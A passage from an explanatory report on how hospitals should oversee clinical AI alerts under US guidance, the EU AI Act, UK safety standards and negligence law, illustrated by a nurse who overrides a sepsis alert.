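Hospitals should keep monitoring AI tools after launch, at a level that matches the risk, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. They should name the people responsible for it. They can build their own monitoring or pay someone else to do it, including the company that supplies their records system. Using that company would be practical for a small hospital with no data scientists, but the company might then be judging its own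 model. A hospital that chooses this option should at least count the false alerts itself.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) expects hospitals to interpret the guidance flexibly, which lets both rural and university hospitals follow it. But a hospital could also comply without setting the positive predictive value (PPV) below which it would switch an alert off.

In 2026 CHAI released more detailed playbooks, and the Joint Commission launched a certification for the responsible use of AI. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the certification recognises hospitals that can demonstrate governance, safeguards and monitoring. A hospital with all three might still use an alert that does not help its patients.

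### The European Union's AI Act

European law will place more duties on the hospital itself. Under EU medical-device law, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs assessment by a notified body, an organisation that governments authorise to check devices. The AI Act of 2024 classes AI devices that need this assessment as high-risk and adds requirements for them.

Article 14 of the Act requires the vendor to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The Act doesn't ban opaque models, but a vendor will have to show that staff can interpret the score well enough to oversee the system.

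Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers hospitals, which the Act calls "deployers". A hospital must follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may be dangerous, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A nurse who reviews alerts remotely could serve as an overseer, but only if the nurse has real authority to close them.

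These duties do not yet apply to hospital alerts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them by a year for medical devices because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Already in force | Vendors and hospitals must support their staff's AI literacy |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage |
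| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

An alert that helps an emergency department decide whom to see first might count as triage, in which case the 2027 date could matter. The literacy duty is weaker than in the original Act because hospitals no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of literacy.

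If a vendor first sold a model before August 2028, the high-risk duties apply only once its design changes significantly, except for systems intended for public authorities. The European Union does not specify whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change. If it does, some vendors may put off retraining drifted models to avoid a new assessment.

Vendors can have the same notified body check an alert against both the AI Act and medical device law in one procedure, as Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* confirms. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit because device law already gives equal protection. It can limit the vendor's duty to design for human oversight, but not the hospital's duties under Article 26.

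The rules could change again before 2028. MedTech Europe, an industry group, reports that the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into device law, but that national governments insisted on keeping both sets of rules. The Commission's separate plan to reform device law would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026).

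The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee kept most of the Commission's proposal. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies with a financial interest in the outcome, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU (2026).

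The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, but software that diagnoses or monitors patients can still count as a medical device there. The National Health Service's own safety standard for health software, DCB0160, requires a hospital to name a clinical safety officer, record possible hazards and write a safety case before staff use the system. An opaque alert that nurses might ignore would be an obvious hazard to record.

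### A nurse who disagrees with an alert

Suppose a ward nurse gets a deep-learning alert at 3 pm that a patient is at high risk. The nurse examines the patient, who is comfortable and talkative and has normal vital signs, and doesn't call anyone. At midnight the patient goes to intensive care with sepsis.

| | United States now | European Union from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Should have FDA authorisation, since the alert is probably a device; must disclose source attributes if it supplies the alert with certified records | Must pass an assessment under both laws and let staff interpret and override the alert |
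| Hospital | Has voluntary guidance on testing, training and monitoring | Must assign trained overseers with authority, monitor the alert and keep its logs |
| Nurse | Must meet ordinary professional standards | Must meet ordinary professional standards, and can disregard the alert |

None of these rules requires the nurse to obey the alert. The nurse's duties come from professional standards and hospital policy. The policy might require a doctor to see every flagged patient, or it might let the nurse close an alert after examining the patient.

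Both legal systems rely on the nurse's judgement as a safeguard, with little evidence that it works. The American exemption is based on the assumption that professionals who can review the basis for advice won't rely on it too heavily. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians who could see heat maps still did much worse with a biased model than with no model. The FDA recognises that such a review is unrealistic in urgent situations, but clearing the alert as a device doesn't give the nurse any more time to do it.

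The AI Act calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but the experiments that found large effects from it did not test whether awareness reduces it. A hospital could meet the training requirement with an hour-long course without knowing whether its nurses had become better at spotting wrong alerts.

### Liability for ignoring or following an alert

Courts seem to have decided few cases about AI alerts, so lawyers mostly have to rely on ordinary negligence law. If the patient sued, a court would usually ask whether a reasonably careful nurse would have done the same with the same information. It would also ask whether calling a doctor at 3 pm would have prevented the harm.

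The nurse's defence would be strongest if hospital policy allowed nurses to close alerts and the chart recorded the examination. Dismissing the alert without seeing the patient would be much harder to defend. If hospital policy required a call to a doctor after every alert, the patient's lawyer could use it as evidence that a careful nurse would have called.

Even careful nurses will sometimes dismiss a correct alert. On the hypothetical ward where 15% of alerts are correct, nurses would dismiss 71 alerts after a reassuring bedside check, and 3 of those would be correct. Those three patients' records would show that the software gave a warning and a nurse overruled it. A jury hearing one of these cases would probably not see the 68 patients for whom the nurses were right.

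An experiment with potential jurors suggests that rejecting an AI's advice can be legally risky. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants were less likely to hold the doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting a recommendation for unusual care did not similarly reduce the chance of being held liable. The study did not test nurses' responses to alerts, but checking on a possibly septic patient is standard care, so the finding about standard care is probably more relevant.

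Following a false alert carries less legal risk for the nurse than dismissing a correct one. The usual result is an unnecessary call, and if a doctor then prescribes antibiotics that cause a severe reaction, the court will look mainly at the doctor's decision. Nurses who worry about being sued therefore have a reason to escalate every alert, which would remove the benefit of having them review alerts. A hospital can reduce this pressure by specifying which checks allow a nurse to close an alert, and by supporting nurses who follow the policy and turn out to be wrong.

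The hospital may also be liable, both for its employees' negligence and for its own. Its defense would be weak if it had never tested the alert on its patients, or if nurses had complained for months about false alerts and nobody had acted.

Suing the vendor is harder in the United States, where courts have not settled whether software counts as a product under product liability law. A 2024 EU directive will make such claims easier in Europe. It explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the vendor was careless. If technical complexity makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it when the patient shows that it is likely.
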